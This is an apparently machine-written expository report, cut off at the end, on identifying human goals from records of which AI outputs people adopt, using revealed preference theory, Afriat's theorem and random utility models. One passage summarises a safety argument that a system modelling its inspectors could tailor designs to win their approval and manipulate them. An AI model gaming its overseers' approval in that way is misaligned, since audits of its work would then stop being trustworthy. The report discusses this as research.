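# Identifying human goals from records of which AI outputs people chose

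## What an adoption record contains and what identifying a goal means

People who use an AI system adopt some of its outputs and not others. A programmer accepts one suggested function and dismisses the next, or an engineer sends one of four generated designs to the workshop. An adoption record is a log of these decisions, which may or may not include the outputs people passed over. People have reasons for what they adopt, so the log carries some information about their goals. The question is how much, and whether an observer could work out those goals from the log alone.

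Economists and computer scientists have long studied similar problems. Economists infer what people want from what they buy and from sequences of decisions, such as when to trade in a car. Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's actions and infers the scoring rule the person seems to be maximising. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that in each, many different sets of preferences can explain the same behaviour. Researchers decide between them by assuming something about how the person chooses. Choices therefore identify a goal only under such an assumption, and a different assumption can lead to a different goal.

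### One adoption and five explanations

In this report, a solver is an AI system that answers problems in one domain, such as mathematics or engineering design. Suppose a mathematician asks a solver to prove a lemma, and it returns three correct proofs. Proof A is short. Proof B is constructive, meaning it shows how to build the object whose existence the lemma asserts. Proof C is general and covers more cases than she asked about. She adopts A and pastes it into her paper.

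Several explanations fit her choice of A. The most obvious is that she values brevity. A may also be the only one of the three proofs she can follow, or it may have come first in the list and she never read the others. A co-author may need A for a later step in their joint paper. Or she may have wanted a constructive proof all along and settled for A because she wrongly believes that B has a gap.

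| Explanation | What she wants | What would help an observer to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| She values brevity | A short proof | Her choices over many menus in which length varies separately from everything else |
| A is the only proof she follows | A proof she understands | Her training, or the line at which she stopped reading B |
| A came first in the list | Any correct proof, quickly | The order on the screen, and occasions on which the order changed |
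| A co-author needs A | A finished joint paper | Messages that the two exchanged outside the solver |
| She wrongly believes B has a gap | A constructive proof | What she believed about B when she chose |

The differences matter because, if she misjudged B, a solver that responds to her choice with shorter, less constructive proofs moves away from what she wants. Her next adoptions may well seem to confirm that the change was right.

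### What the log holds and what it leaves out

The simplest log records only which output someone adopted on each occasion. A fuller log may also include the query, the rejected outputs and their order, an identifier that links one person's choices over time, and traces of later use, such as whether the person kept the output, rewrote it or deleted it the next day. The rejected outputs are especially valuable because choosing a short proof is little evidence of a preference for short proofs if all the options were short.

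Even a full log usually lacks the mathematician's beliefs, her reasons, the advice she took from colleagues, and the alternatives she had elsewhere, such as a proof in a textbook. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume in their models that the person sees more of her situation than the analyst does, so someone who decides by a fixed rule can look random to the analyst. For example, the mathematician might always choose the short proof for a talk and the general one for a monograph. If the log didn't record the occasion, her choices would look random.

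Collecting more of the same log does not repair such gaps. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the point with missing data, and his argument carries over directly. Take some invented figures. A company wants to know how often its users adopt the shortest proof on offer. In 60 per cent of sessions the log shows which proof the user took, and in those sessions the share is 70 per cent. In the other 40 per cent the user copied the text by hand and the log shows nothing. The overall share is then

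0.7 × 0.6 + *x* × 0.4,

where *x* is the unknown share in the unlogged sessions. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, the overall share lies somewhere between 42 and 82 per cent. Ten times as many sessions would leave that interval just as wide, because new sessions bring new gaps with them. The company could assume that the gaps have nothing to do with the proof adopted, and it would then get exactly 70 per cent. Manski considers assumptions of this sort rarely credible for data from passive observation. Here there is a plain reason for doubt, since a short proof is easier to copy by hand than a long one.

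### Goals, preferences and the chooser model

The menu is the set of options from which a person chooses on one occasion. Here it is A, B and C and, strictly, any proof the mathematician could have written herself. Her preference is her ranking of those options, and a utility function gives higher numbers to the options she ranks higher. Her goal is what she is trying to bring about, which may differ from the option she chooses. If her co-author needs A, for example, her goal is a finished paper and A is a means to it. In tasks with many steps, researchers represent goals with a reward function, which gives a number to each step. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

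None of these yields a choice without a chooser model, an assumption about how goals, beliefs and errors turn into choices. "She always takes the option with the highest utility" is a chooser model, and so is "she takes the first proof that looks acceptable". A popular compromise is the Boltzmann-rational chooser, who takes better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Nobody knows the right model for people. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the AI researcher Rohin Shah on his podcast AXRP, says that people do not pursue their goals optimally, and that we cannot write their exact way of falling short into a program because we do not know that either. Behaviour alone cannot show which goal and chooser model are right, because very different pairings of the two fit every choice that a chooser of unknown rationality could make.

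### Identification and estimation

An observer can fail to recover a goal because the log is too short, or because no log of that kind, however long, would determine it. The first is a problem of estimation, which concerns what a finite sample supports, and the second is a problem of identification, which concerns what would remain undetermined with unlimited data. Manski credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with formally distinguishing the two in 1949. Koopmans supposed that the analyst already knew the exact probability of every possible observation, and asked which quantities that knowledge would determine. Lewbel (2019), in *The Identification Zoo*, counts over two dozen terms for identification in econometrics. Here, a goal is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, determine it uniquely.

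Observational equivalence is the obstacle to identifying a goal. In their New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics entry, *identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call two structures observationally equivalent if both give the same probabilities to essentially all possible observations. A model is identifiable if no two distinct structures in it are observationally equivalent. For an adoption record, a structure is a goal together with a chooser model.

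Suppose the mathematician faces many menus, always with the short proof first, the constructive proof second and the general proof third, and adopts them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities equals the difference in value between the two options, in units set by how noisily she chooses. The short proof is then worth ln(0.6/0.3) ≈ 0.69 more to her than the constructive one, and the constructive proof ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.10 more than the general one. The choice probabilities determine only these differences and not the absolute values, as Rawat and Rust note for the general case.

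Suppose instead that she does not care about style, and takes the top item 60 per cent of the time, the middle item 30 per cent and the bottom item 10 per cent. The log would look the same. With 20 menus, an analyst would know the 60 per cent figure give or take about 11 percentage points, and with 2,000 menus, give or take about one. The extra menus make the estimate more precise, but they don't help the analyst distinguish a taste for short proofs from a habit of taking the top item. Shuffling the order would, because her choices would follow the short proof to its new positions only if she preferred short proofs.

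Between an exact answer and no answer lies partial identification, in which unlimited data narrow the candidates to a set without narrowing them to one. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), a paper on causal inference, lays out the possibilities in a notation that fits goals equally well. Write Θ for all the candidates, θ₀ for the true one, and *I* for the set that survives once the analyst has combined the full distribution of the data with the maintained assumptions. Then:

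- *I* = {θ₀} is point identification;
- {θ₀} ⊊ *I* ⊊ Θ is partial identification;
- *I* = Θ means that the data carry no identifying information about the target.

Let Θ be the five explanations in the table. If the solver shuffles its lists and the mathematician still adopts A wherever it appears, list order is ruled out and four explanations remain. The analyst could then assume that the mathematician understood all three proofs, judged them correctly and chose for herself alone. That leaves only brevity, but the analyst has ruled out the other three explanations by assumption rather than from the record of choices. Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

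Manski says he knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He is replying to the many researchers who would rather pick one hypothesis, often the simplest, than report a set. His reply has some force in the mathematician's case, where "She likes short proofs" is the simplest explanation, but its simplicity is no evidence against the explanation involving the co-author.

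### Predicting, ranking and acting

The remaining ambiguity matters more for some purposes than for others. The least demanding purpose is predicting the next adoption, which does not require knowing any goals. Rawat and Rust describe a family of methods, known as imitation learning or behavioural cloning, that learn a person's decision rule from pairs of situations and actions without assuming that the actions are good. As long as the solver keeps presenting similar menus in the same way, all five explanations imply that the mathematician will adopt another proof like A.

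A reward function can predict a person's choices perfectly without explaining them. Rawat and Rust show that if each action's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, a Boltzmann-rational chooser with those rewards reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. The rewards are generally not the person's own.

Ranking outputs by what the person wants is harder than predicting which one she will take. If she wrongly believes that B has a gap, then B belongs above A in the ranking, although "she will take A" remains the correct prediction. An observer can catch a wrong prediction by reading the next line of the log, but may never catch a wrong ranking there, because the log records what she took and not what would have served her better.

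The hardest task is to know her goals well enough to act on them in situations that the log does not cover. Economists need this kind of knowledge when they forecast the effect of an untried policy. Denmark has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world, and the tax has varied little over the years, so it is hard to predict the effect of a cut from past sales alone. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, used Danish car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed what they would do under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax leaves most citizens better off, raises total revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. The forecast depends on the estimated preferences being right, and past data alone cannot confirm that, because two reward functions that are observationally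 equivalent in one environment can imply different behaviour once the environment changes.

A solver would be in the same position if it started work on the mathematician's next problem before she asked. It should look for a short argument if she values brevity, spell out the background if she could not follow B, and explain the step she thought was missing if she misread B. But acting well does not always require fully identifying the goal. Rawat and Rust point to results showing that some predictions about new environments hold for every reward function consistent with the data. Likewise, if the solver discovers an error in A after the mathematician has adopted it, she would want to know under all five explanations.

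### Why ask this about solvers confined to one domain

An AI system that has read much of what people have written can use a great deal of prior knowledge to interpret an adoption record. The task is harder for a solver with no model of people, and some safety researchers have argued for building systems of roughly that kind. The best-known statement of this position is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an Alignment Forum post by Kumar (DeepMind) and Garrabrant (Machine Intelligence Research Institute). It distinguishes what people actually want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate things, such as approval or a judgement that something looks good. Adopting an AI output falls into the second category.

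Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that audits of an AI system's work are less reliable when the system has a model of what people approve of. Suppose an advanced system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before building it. If the system knows about transit but nothing about its inspectors, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what they approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval. Passing inspection is then weaker evidence that the design is good, just as an exam score is weaker evidence of ability when the student has practised on past papers. Kumar and Garrabrant add that bugs are more dangerous in a system that knows people well, because it can manipulate them more easily and an error in how it encodes their values could aim it at outcomes they would especially hate. They also worry, with less emphasis, that a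 detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, or might contain a subsystem with its own aims.

They do not present the case as decisive. A system without a model of people is harder to use, because somebody must first turn a useful task into a precise specification that doesn't refer to human wishes. But interest in restricted systems has lasted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes limits on a system's generality among its research directions, and gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of escaping control because it can only drive.

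The argument for such solvers weakens if they can learn about people in another way. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, a 2021 post on a related proposal, also judges some leakage inevitable, because the things people make are evidence of how they think. Neither post estimates how much information leaks. Adoption decisions provide more direct information about people than either of these sources. A theorem prover that learns only from axioms and an automatic proof checker learns nothing about the mathematician. Once its developers tune it on the proofs she adopts, its training reflects her judgement, her mistake about B, and any habit she has of reading from the top of the list.

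## What economic theory can infer from one person's consistent choices

Economists have worked with records much like an adoption log since the 1930s. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to base the theory of demand on observable purchases instead of utility, which nobody knew how to measure. By 1948 he was calling the approach revealed preference, and the aim had changed. He argued that, for two goods, a shopper's purchases at enough different prices would trace out her indifference curves, the lines that join bundles she likes equally. Beck (2024), in *The specter of revealed preference theory*, describes how a programme meant to eliminate preference and utility from economics ended up producing tools for deriving utility functions from choices.

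Those tools apply to one person at a time and assume that she never chooses an option when she ranks another available one higher. If this holds, her choices limit what her ranking could be. How much they limit it depends on which options she gets to choose between, and this is the main difficulty when the options are outputs of an AI system.

### The axioms and Afriat's theorem

If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, she presumably likes the one she bought at least as much. Write *p*ₜ for the prices on occasion *t* and *x*ₜ for the bundle she buys then, so that *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is what the bundle from occasion *s* would have cost on occasion *t*. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, call *x*ₜ revealed preferred to *x*ₛ if *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ, and strictly revealed preferred if *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ > *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ. Three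 axioms restrict the patterns that these relations may form:

- The weak axiom is Samuelson's. If *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ and the two bundles differ, then *p*ₛ·*x*ₛ < *p*ₛ·*x*ₜ. A shopper who once passed over *x*ₛ for *x*ₜ buys *x*ₛ only when she cannot afford *x*ₜ.
- The strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker added in 1950, extends this to chains. No series of different bundles may run in a circle, with each revealed preferred to the next and the last revealed preferred to the first.
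- The generalized axiom allows such circles as long as no step in them is strict. If *p*₁·*x*₁ ≥ *p*₁·*x*₂, *p*₂·*x*₂ ≥ *p*₂·*x*₃ and so on up to *x*ₖ, then *p*ₖ·*x*ₖ ≤ *p*ₖ·*x*₁.

Suppose the mathematician, choosing from menus of two proofs, takes A over B, B over C, and C over A. She never reverses herself on any pair, so she satisfies the weak axiom, but no ranking fits all three choices. The strong and generalized axioms rule out such cycles by covering chains of choices. Those two axioms differ on ties. Suppose pens and notebooks each cost 1, and a shopper buys one pen and two notebooks on Monday, then two pens and one notebook on Tuesday. Each bundle costs 3. The strong axiom forbids this because it describes people who have a single favourite in every budget. The generalized axiom allows it because she may like the two bundles equally.

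Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any purchases, so a constant utility function fits every possible record. To make the theory testable, the analyst has to assume something more, usually that near every bundle there is another the shopper would like better. Economists call this local non-satiation.

With that in place, Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that the following four statements about a finite set of purchases are either all true or all false:

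1. Some locally non-satiated preference explains the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom.
3. There are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every occasion, such that *u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) for all *s* and *t*.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

In the third statement, *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle from occasion *t*, and λₜ is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the shopper on that occasion. The inequality limits how much better *x*ₛ can be than *x*ₜ: at most its extra cost on occasion *t*, converted into utility at the rate λₜ. If *x*ₛ would have cost less than *x*ₜ, the extra cost is negative and *x*ₛ must have lower utility. A computer can check whether suitable numbers exist by linear programming. If they do, the formula

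*U*(*x*) = minₜ [*u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ·(*x* − *x*ₜ)]

gives a utility function that explains every purchase in the set.

The theorem also limits what purchases can reveal about the shopper's true utility function. A concave function gives a mixture of two bundles at least the average of their utilities. Some people may instead prefer a lot of one thing to a little of each. But since the first statement implies the fourth, some concave function also explains whatever such a person buys on a finite number of trips. The purchases therefore cannot establish even the general shape of what the shopper maximises, though they can refute the claim that she maximises anything sensible.

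### Two bundles bought at two prices

A small example shows how the test works and how little passing it can mean. A shopper buys pens and notebooks on two days. On day 1, a pen costs 1 and a notebook costs 2. On day 2, a pen costs 2 and a notebook costs 1. The two bundles to compare are one pen with two notebooks and two pens with one notebook.

| | Cost of bundle (1, 2) | Cost of bundle (2, 1) |
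|---|---|---|
| Day 1, prices (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Day 2, prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |

Suppose she buys (1, 2) on day 1 and (2, 1) on day 2. On each day she spends 5 when the other bundle would have cost 4, so each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, which violates all three axioms. Afriat's inequalities become *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because both λs are positive.

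In 1973 Afriat suggested a way to measure how serious a violation is. On each day the shopper could have bought the other bundle for four fifths of what she spent, so an analyst can still treat her as a maximiser by allowing her to waste a fifth of her budget. Experimenters use this kind of measure when they test the axioms in the laboratory, where few people are perfectly consistent.

If the bundles are swapped, she buys (2, 1) on day 1 and (1, 2) on day 2, spending 4 each time. She could not have afforded the other bundle on either day, because it cost 5, so her choices are consistent. The inequalities are now *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + λ₂. They hold if *u*₁ = *u*₂ = 0 and both λs are 1. They also hold if *u*₁ = 10, *u*₂ = 0 and λ₂ is at least 10, or if *u*₁ = 0, *u*₂ = 10 and λ₁ is at least 10. So the shopper may like the two bundles equally, or may much prefer either one. Her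 purchases do show that she likes each bundle at least as much as anything else she could have afforded that day, such as four pens and no notebooks on day 1.

So there are two ways to pass. One is to be consistent, and the other is never to get the chance to contradict oneself.

### When every output is new

Adoption logs have no prices, but the theory does not strictly need them. Cosaert and Demuynck, in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, derive revealed preference conditions for people who choose from a finite list instead of a budget. If the mathematician adopts A from a menu that contains B, then A is revealed preferred to B. Prices let an analyst recognise a strict preference, since a shopper who passes over a cheaper bundle could have bought it and spent the difference on something else. Without prices, the analyst has to assume that the mathematician liked A strictly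 better, because someone who does not care which proof she uses could produce any log.

A harder problem is that a generative solver usually writes something new for each query, whereas a supermarket sells the same milk every week. Suppose the mathematician chooses one of three proofs on Monday and one of three different proofs on Tuesday, and that no proof ever appears again. She can't contradict herself, because that would require choosing on one day a proof she had passed over on another. Her log will satisfy every axiom however erratically she chooses, so satisfying them is no evidence that she is consistent.

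The log also doesn't show how proofs from different days rank against each other. Six proofs, three from each of two days, have 720 possible strict rankings. Monday's adoption rules out two thirds of them and Tuesday's rules out two thirds of the rest, which leaves 80. Monday's adopted proof ranks above Tuesday's in 40 of these and below it in the other 40. A thousand more days would add only separate facts of the same kind, none of which would help to predict Wednesday's choice.

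Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, notes that a person's past votes between candidates P and Q help predict a vote between R and S only to the extent that they are evidence of what the voter thinks about the candidates' policies and personalities. New candidates have things in common with earlier ones. To predict choices between new outputs, an analyst of adoption logs likewise has to describe outputs by features that recur.

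Suppose a mathematician values proofs by their length and by whether they are constructive. Each page lowers a proof's value to her by α, and being constructive raises it by β, so a constructive proof of *n* pages has the value β − *n*α and a non-constructive one has the value −*n*α. On Monday she chooses a two-page non-constructive proof over a five-page constructive one. Then −2α > β − 5α, so β < 3α. On Tuesday she chooses a four-page constructive proof over a three-page non-constructive one, so β > α. Although all four proofs are different, the two choices can be combined because they depend on the same α and β. Together they imply that she dislikes length and that the most extra pages she would accept to get a constructive proof is between one and three. The analyst can predict that she would turn down a constructive proof four pages longer than a non-constructive one, but not what she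 would do if it were two pages longer.

Once the outputs are described by features, her choices can contradict each other again. If on Wednesday she prefers an ordinary proof to a constructive one of equal length, β must be negative, and no pair of weights fits all three days. The analyst cannot tell from the log whether she is inconsistent, whether the model omits a feature that mattered to her, such as generality, or whether it was wrong to add the values up in this way.

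Features also have to vary separately, and the person choosing has no control over that. Imagine that every constructive proof the solver writes is exactly three pages longer than the alternative. The difference in value is then β − 3α in every menu, and only that combination affects her choices. If she always takes the ordinary proof, β is less than 3α, which leaves very different people in play:

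- She dislikes length and does not care whether a proof is constructive (α = 1, β = 0).
- She likes constructive proofs enough to read two extra pages, but not three (α = 1, β = 2).
- She does not mind length but dislikes constructive proofs (α = 0, β = −1).

All three people would produce the same log, no matter how many menus it contained. A single constructive proof of the same length as its rival would distinguish them, because only the second person would be certain to choose it and only the third would be certain to reject it. Whether such a proof ever appears depends on the solver.

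### What a consistent record gives

In the best case, the features vary, the mathematician chooses consistently, and the analyst has described the proofs as the mathematician sees them. The analyst can then infer how she ranks the options that the solver offered her, and perhaps others with the same features.

That ranking doesn't show how strongly she prefers one output to another. If she puts A above B and B above C, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 describe her choices, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. The page weights show how many pages she would trade for a constructive proof, but multiplying both α and β by ten would leave every choice the same. The log doesn't show whether getting a worse proof would upset her badly or barely annoy her. The analyst had to assume that she was Boltzmann-rational to get numerical differences in utility from choice frequencies.

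The ranking also omits outcomes that nobody can offer her. Hausman argues that a theory which equates preference with choice cannot include preferences about such outcomes, although people plainly have them and act on them. A player in a game cares about what the opponent will do next, and a voter cares about who wins. The mathematician may care most about whether her conjecture is true or whether a journal accepts her paper. These could be her goals, but she will never be offered them as alternatives to proof A. The ranking does not show what is good for her either. In one of Hausman's examples, a woman prefers that one party win the Senate, although she rightly believes that the result will not affect her own interests.

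Choices also don't show the reasons behind a person's ranking. Beck repeats an example by the philosopher Francesco Guala in which two neighbours, Tony and Vince, both decline to pay towards a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to go ahead but expects nobody else to contribute, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Their choices match until other neighbours start giving money, when Tony contributes and Vince still declines. Tony's regret would have been an earlier clue to the difference, but a record of choices would not include it.

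Some economists would deny that anything is missing here. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer held in 2008 that the content of an economic theory is only what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, answer that this confuses a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists, for example, study pots to learn how people lived. Dietrich and List also see no reason for economists to use only choices when they could also use what people say, or physiological evidence. Their argument is persuasive for adoption logs, because a liking for short proofs and a co-author's request are different hypotheses about the mathematician even if her choices fit both, and an analyst who could ask her would soon find out which was true.

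### Choices that depend on the menu

All of this assumes that a person's ranking of two options stays the same whatever else is on offer. The economist Amartya Sen gave examples, the best known in 1993, of sensible people whose rankings change with the menu. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl. She would like it, but taking the last apple is rude, so she takes nothing. If the bowl had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her preference between an apple and nothing therefore reverses when a second apple is added, which violates the weak axiom even though there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

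In another of Sen's examples, the menu itself provides information. Someone you barely know invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. If he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you stay at home because you have learned something about him, even though you like tea as much as before.

A mathematician might accept a solver's proof when it is the only one offered, but write her own when the same proof is offered alongside a second one with an elementary blunder, because the blunder makes her doubt everything on the list. An analyst who applied the axioms of consistent choice mechanically would conclude that her preferences were inconsistent, when she was using the list of proofs to judge how reliable the solver was.

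The standard way to remove the contradiction is to describe the options in more detail, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options. Hausman does the same for someone who wants bread for breakfast if there is butter and cereal if there is not. He treats bread when there is butter and bread when there is none as different options. He adds that if a description had to include everything that could affect a ranking, each option would have to be a complete state of the world, and he regards economists' less detailed descriptions as a useful idealisation.

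Each time the analyst repairs an inconsistency in an adoption log by splitting an option in two, fewer pairs of options recur and the axioms rule out less. If every option's description includes its full menu, no option ever appears in two menus, so once again no choices in the log could violate the axioms. Beck discusses a proposal by Roberto Fumagalli to allow a new distinction only if one can show that the person's preferences track it. That would stop the analyst from explaining away every inconsistency, but to apply it the analyst would already need to know something about the person's preferences.

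### Does a choice reveal a preference without a belief?

A person's choices can be perfectly consistent and still misrepresent her preferences if she has misunderstood her options. This is Hausman's main objection to revealed preference theory, and he has pressed it for more than two decades. In *Revealed-Preference Theory* (2011), a chapter of his book on preference and welfare, he argues that economists in practice treat preferences as subjective states that determine choices only in combination with beliefs. Hausman illustrates this with another of Guala's examples, in which Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli despite having opposite preferences. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks that it is closed.

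In its strongest form, the objection is that with suitable beliefs, any set of choices is compatible with any set of preferences (Berneman, 2016, *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*). Hausman accepts that choices reveal preferences once the analyst knows the beliefs, but Berneman thinks that even then they may not. An investor may want the highest return, believe that a soybean fund will deliver it, and still buy a different fund because she pressed the wrong button or acted on a sudden emotion. An analyst who knew her belief and saw her purchase would wrongly conclude that she prefers lower returns. One could reply that the purchase shows what she really believed, but then the analyst could not know her beliefs before she chose, and so could not use them to interpret her choice.

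The philosopher Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that beliefs matter but argues that economists need only a limited mentalism, in which beliefs help to settle which options a person is choosing between. A preference is still just a pattern in what the person does or would choose. On this view, Tony does not choose Bella Napoli over Vesuvio, because he believes Vesuvio is not available. As Beck explains the proposal, a description of the options has to agree with what the person believes about them and include any feature she perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice. The appeal is that economists can study choices without a theory of what goes on in people's heads.

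Beck objects to the requirement about features. The obvious reason to include one of a person's beliefs about an option in its description, and leave out another, is that she cares about the first and not the second. An economist who describes the options this way is already using information about what motivates her, under a different name.

Hausman objects that Thoma's options are no longer observable. Tony and Vincent walk into the same restaurant, and on her account they make different choices, but nobody could tell by watching them. He also objects to counting what a person would choose as behaviour. He says that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, and that a disposition to choose toast if one believed it was available is a preference in the ordinary mental sense.

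Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) is mostly about method. She argues that the descriptions that best capture a person's choices may not match anything in that person's mind. She would therefore choose descriptions only for how well they capture choices, then ask which mental states explain the resulting patterns. She expects the explanations to involve particular aspects of the options more often than complete rankings of them.

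A related objection is that if a preference is only a pattern of choices, it seems odd to cite it as the reason for one of those choices. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection rests on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. Beck considers a different defence, also found in Vredenburgh's work, that one choice can count as a cause of another. He asks what would happen if somebody altered a single choice and nothing else. Suppose a fault in the solver's interface inserts A when the mathematician has clicked on B. She would presumably still click on a constructive proof next time, because the fault has not affected whatever in her produces both choices. To predict what she will do next, the solver has to learn about that source, and her adoptions are only evidence of it.

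Suppose the mathematician wants a constructive proof but adopts A, the short proof, because she wrongly believes that B, the constructive one, has a gap. On Hausman's view of preference, she prefers B, and an analyst who writes down "prefers A to B" has mistaken the joint effect of a preference and a false belief for a preference. Thoma would say that she was choosing between a sound short proof and a constructive proof with a gap, and that she prefers the sound one. This is true, and it is compatible with her wanting a constructive proof. Beck would ask how the analyst knew to mention the supposed gap in B rather than, say, its notation, and the answer must be that the analyst knew she cares about soundness. Berneman would add that she may have meant to paste B and pasted A by accident.

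Hausman and Thoma disagree about what to call her preference, but on either account an analyst who has only the log cannot work out what she wants, because the log does not show her beliefs. On Hausman's account the analyst cannot tell which preference led to the choice, and on Thoma's the analyst cannot tell which options she was choosing between. Someone could learn that she wants a constructive proof by asking her why she passed over B, or the solver could offer B again with the disputed step written out in full and see whether she switches.

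## Pooled records and menus selected by the system

One person rarely makes enough comparable choices to determine how they rank the options, so analysts usually pool the records of many users. Pooling turns single choices into frequencies, such as the share of users who adopt A when a solver offers both A and B. With suitable assumptions, these frequencies provide information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. But a pooled record mixes people with different goals, and the users who saw one menu may differ from those who saw another. AI systems make this second problem worse because they choose what to offer, often by predicting what each user will like.

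### Random utility and the noise scale

Economists usually explain choice frequencies with a random utility model. Each option has a value made up of a fixed part and a random part, and the person takes the option with the highest total. The random part covers mood, haste and anything else that the analyst can't see. Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021), in *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, set out the standard version, in which the random parts are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability of choosing option *i* from menu *C* then follows the logit formula,

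P(*i* | *C*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/σ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/σ),

where *u*ᵢ is the fixed value of option *i*, σ is the scale of the noise, and the sum runs over everything on the menu. This is the Boltzmann-rational chooser again, and researchers use the same formula for tasks with many steps.

Suppose 73 per cent of users adopt A from a menu of A and B. The formula gives (*u*_A − *u*_B)/σ = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1. A gap of 1 with noise of 1 fits this result, and so does a gap of 10 with noise of 10. Data from more users or more menus would not distinguish between these cases, because multiplying every value and σ by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Analysts usually set σ to 1 and report values in units of σ.

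For a single group of users this does little harm, since the analyst can still say that the gap between A and B is, for example, twice the gap between B and C. Comparisons between groups are less safe. If 73 per cent of mathematicians and 95 per cent of engineers adopt the shorter of two proofs, the engineers' ratio of gap to noise is about three times as large. The engineers may care three times as much about brevity, or they may care the same amount and choose with a third of the noise, perhaps because they read more carefully. A developer therefore cannot tell from these figures which group would suffer more from long proofs.

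### Which tastes go together

The logit formula implies that the ratio of A's adoptions to B's stays the same whatever else is on the menu. Tomlinson and colleagues note that a mixed group can break this rule even if each member obeys it. An analyst of pooled records therefore needs to allow for people with different preferences, and the natural quantity to estimate is the share of users who hold each possible ranking.

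Choice frequencies do not generally determine those shares, even if the analyst knows them for every possible menu. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, credits the classic counterexample to Peter Fishburn, who published it in 1998. It needs four options. Let *a* and *b* be proofs written in ordinary prose, and *c* and *d* scripts for an automatic proof checker. Options *a* and *c* are short, while *b* and *d* are constructive. Now compare two populations of users:

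| | Half of the users | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First population | *a* > *b* > *c* > *d* | *b* > *a* > *d* > *c* |
| Second population | *a* > *b* > *d* > *c* | *b* > *a* > *c* > *d* |

Everyone in both populations prefers prose to scripts. When both prose proofs are on the menu, half of each population takes *a* and half takes *b*. When only one is on the menu, everyone takes it, and when neither is, half take *c* and half take *d*. So the two populations produce the same frequencies on all menus. But people who like short prose also like short scripts in the first population and constructive scripts in the second. If a user has adopted *a* and needs a script, the solver should write *c* in the first population and *d* in the second, but the pooled record gives it no basis for choosing between them.

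An identifier that links choices by person solves this problem. If the same users choose from {*a*, *b*} and later from {*c*, *d*}, the first population produces the pairs (*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *d*), and the second produces (*a*, *d*) and (*b*, *c*). *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), a paper on choices between gambles, makes the more general point that joint data on choices across menus can improve identification, and that a few menus may be enough if the analyst restricts the preferences people might have. The method assumes that a person's ranking stays the same between choices, so it can mislead if what she wants depends on the occasion.

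Without links, choice frequencies can still determine a unique mix of preferences if the options are lotteries. They do so when people rank lotteries by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is the case studied in *Random Expected Utility* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2006). Lin gives a short proof of this result. The simplest case has three outcomes: no proof, a partial proof and a full proof. Set the value of no proof at 0 and of a full proof at 1, and let *v* be the value of a partial proof to a given person. If she can choose between a guaranteed partial proof and a gamble that gives a full proof with probability *t* and no proof otherwise, she gambles if *v* is below *t*. The share of people who gamble is therefore the share with *v* below *t*, and raising *t* from 0 to 1 reveals the whole distribution of *v*. With more outcomes, each person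 has several unknown values. Suitable pairs of lotteries then reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of those values, and a theorem by Cramér and Wold shows that these distributions together determine how the values are jointly distributed across people.

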